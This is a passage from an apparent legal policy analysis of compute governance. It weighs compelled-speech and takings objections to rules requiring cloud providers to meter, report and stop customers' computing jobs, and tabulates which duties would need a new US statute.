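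Lu objects that if code is speech, forcing a company to write a decryption tool may be compelled speech. Courts have accepted that code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) the Second Circuit allowed the government more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. Manufacturers have written wiretap software because of CALEA for decades, and no court appears to have held that this violates the First Amendment. A billing report or a tool for stopping jobs looks more like wiretap software than like a statement of belief. Lu's argument is stronger against an order to write and sign code that breaks a company's own security, the kind of order Apple faced in 2016.

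#### Taking property without payment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing landlords to accept a cable company's equipment on their buildings was a taking, however little space the equipment took up. But the Court distinguished this from rules that make landlords install equipment of their own, such as smoke detectors.

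That distinction favours CALEA's approach. A provider that builds and controls its own metering system is like the landlord with the smoke detector. A regulator that installed its own monitoring device inside a data centre would look more like the cable company, and might have to compensate the provider.

For rules that do not involve a physical occupation, courts weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Requiring a $300 modification to a $30,000 accelerator is unlikely to count as a taking. A rule that made a provider scrap $3 billion of recently bought accelerators because they could not support a new function would be much more vulnerable to a takings challenge. Trade secrets can also be property, so a regulator that promised to keep a developer's code confidential and then published it might owe compensation.

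### Which duties need a new statute

The table separates foreign customers and sites, where emergency and export powers apply, from American customers using machines in the United States. "Possible" means that an agency could make a reasonable legal argument, whether or not it has tried.

| Duty | Foreign customers or sites | American customers at American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers and their owners | Existing law is enough | New statute |
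| Report large customers' usage | Existing law is probably enough | Possible under the Defense Production Act, but easy to challenge or revoke |
| Be able to total any customer's computing to a set standard | Possible as an export licence condition | New statute |
| Be able to stop one job promptly | Possible as an export licence condition | New statute |
| Stop a particular customer's work | Existing law is enough for sanctions and export controls | New statute, if the only ground is that the work is dangerous |
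| Build functions into chips | Possible for exported chips; the Chip Security Act might require location checks | New statute |

States could fill part of the gap in US law, as California nearly did. But a developer could rent accelerators in another state, and a state might struggle to impose duties on a data centre beyond its borders. Providers would also face several definitions of "cluster" and "prompt shutdown" unless the states agreed on common ones. A federal statute would work better for duties that depend on adding up computing nationwide.
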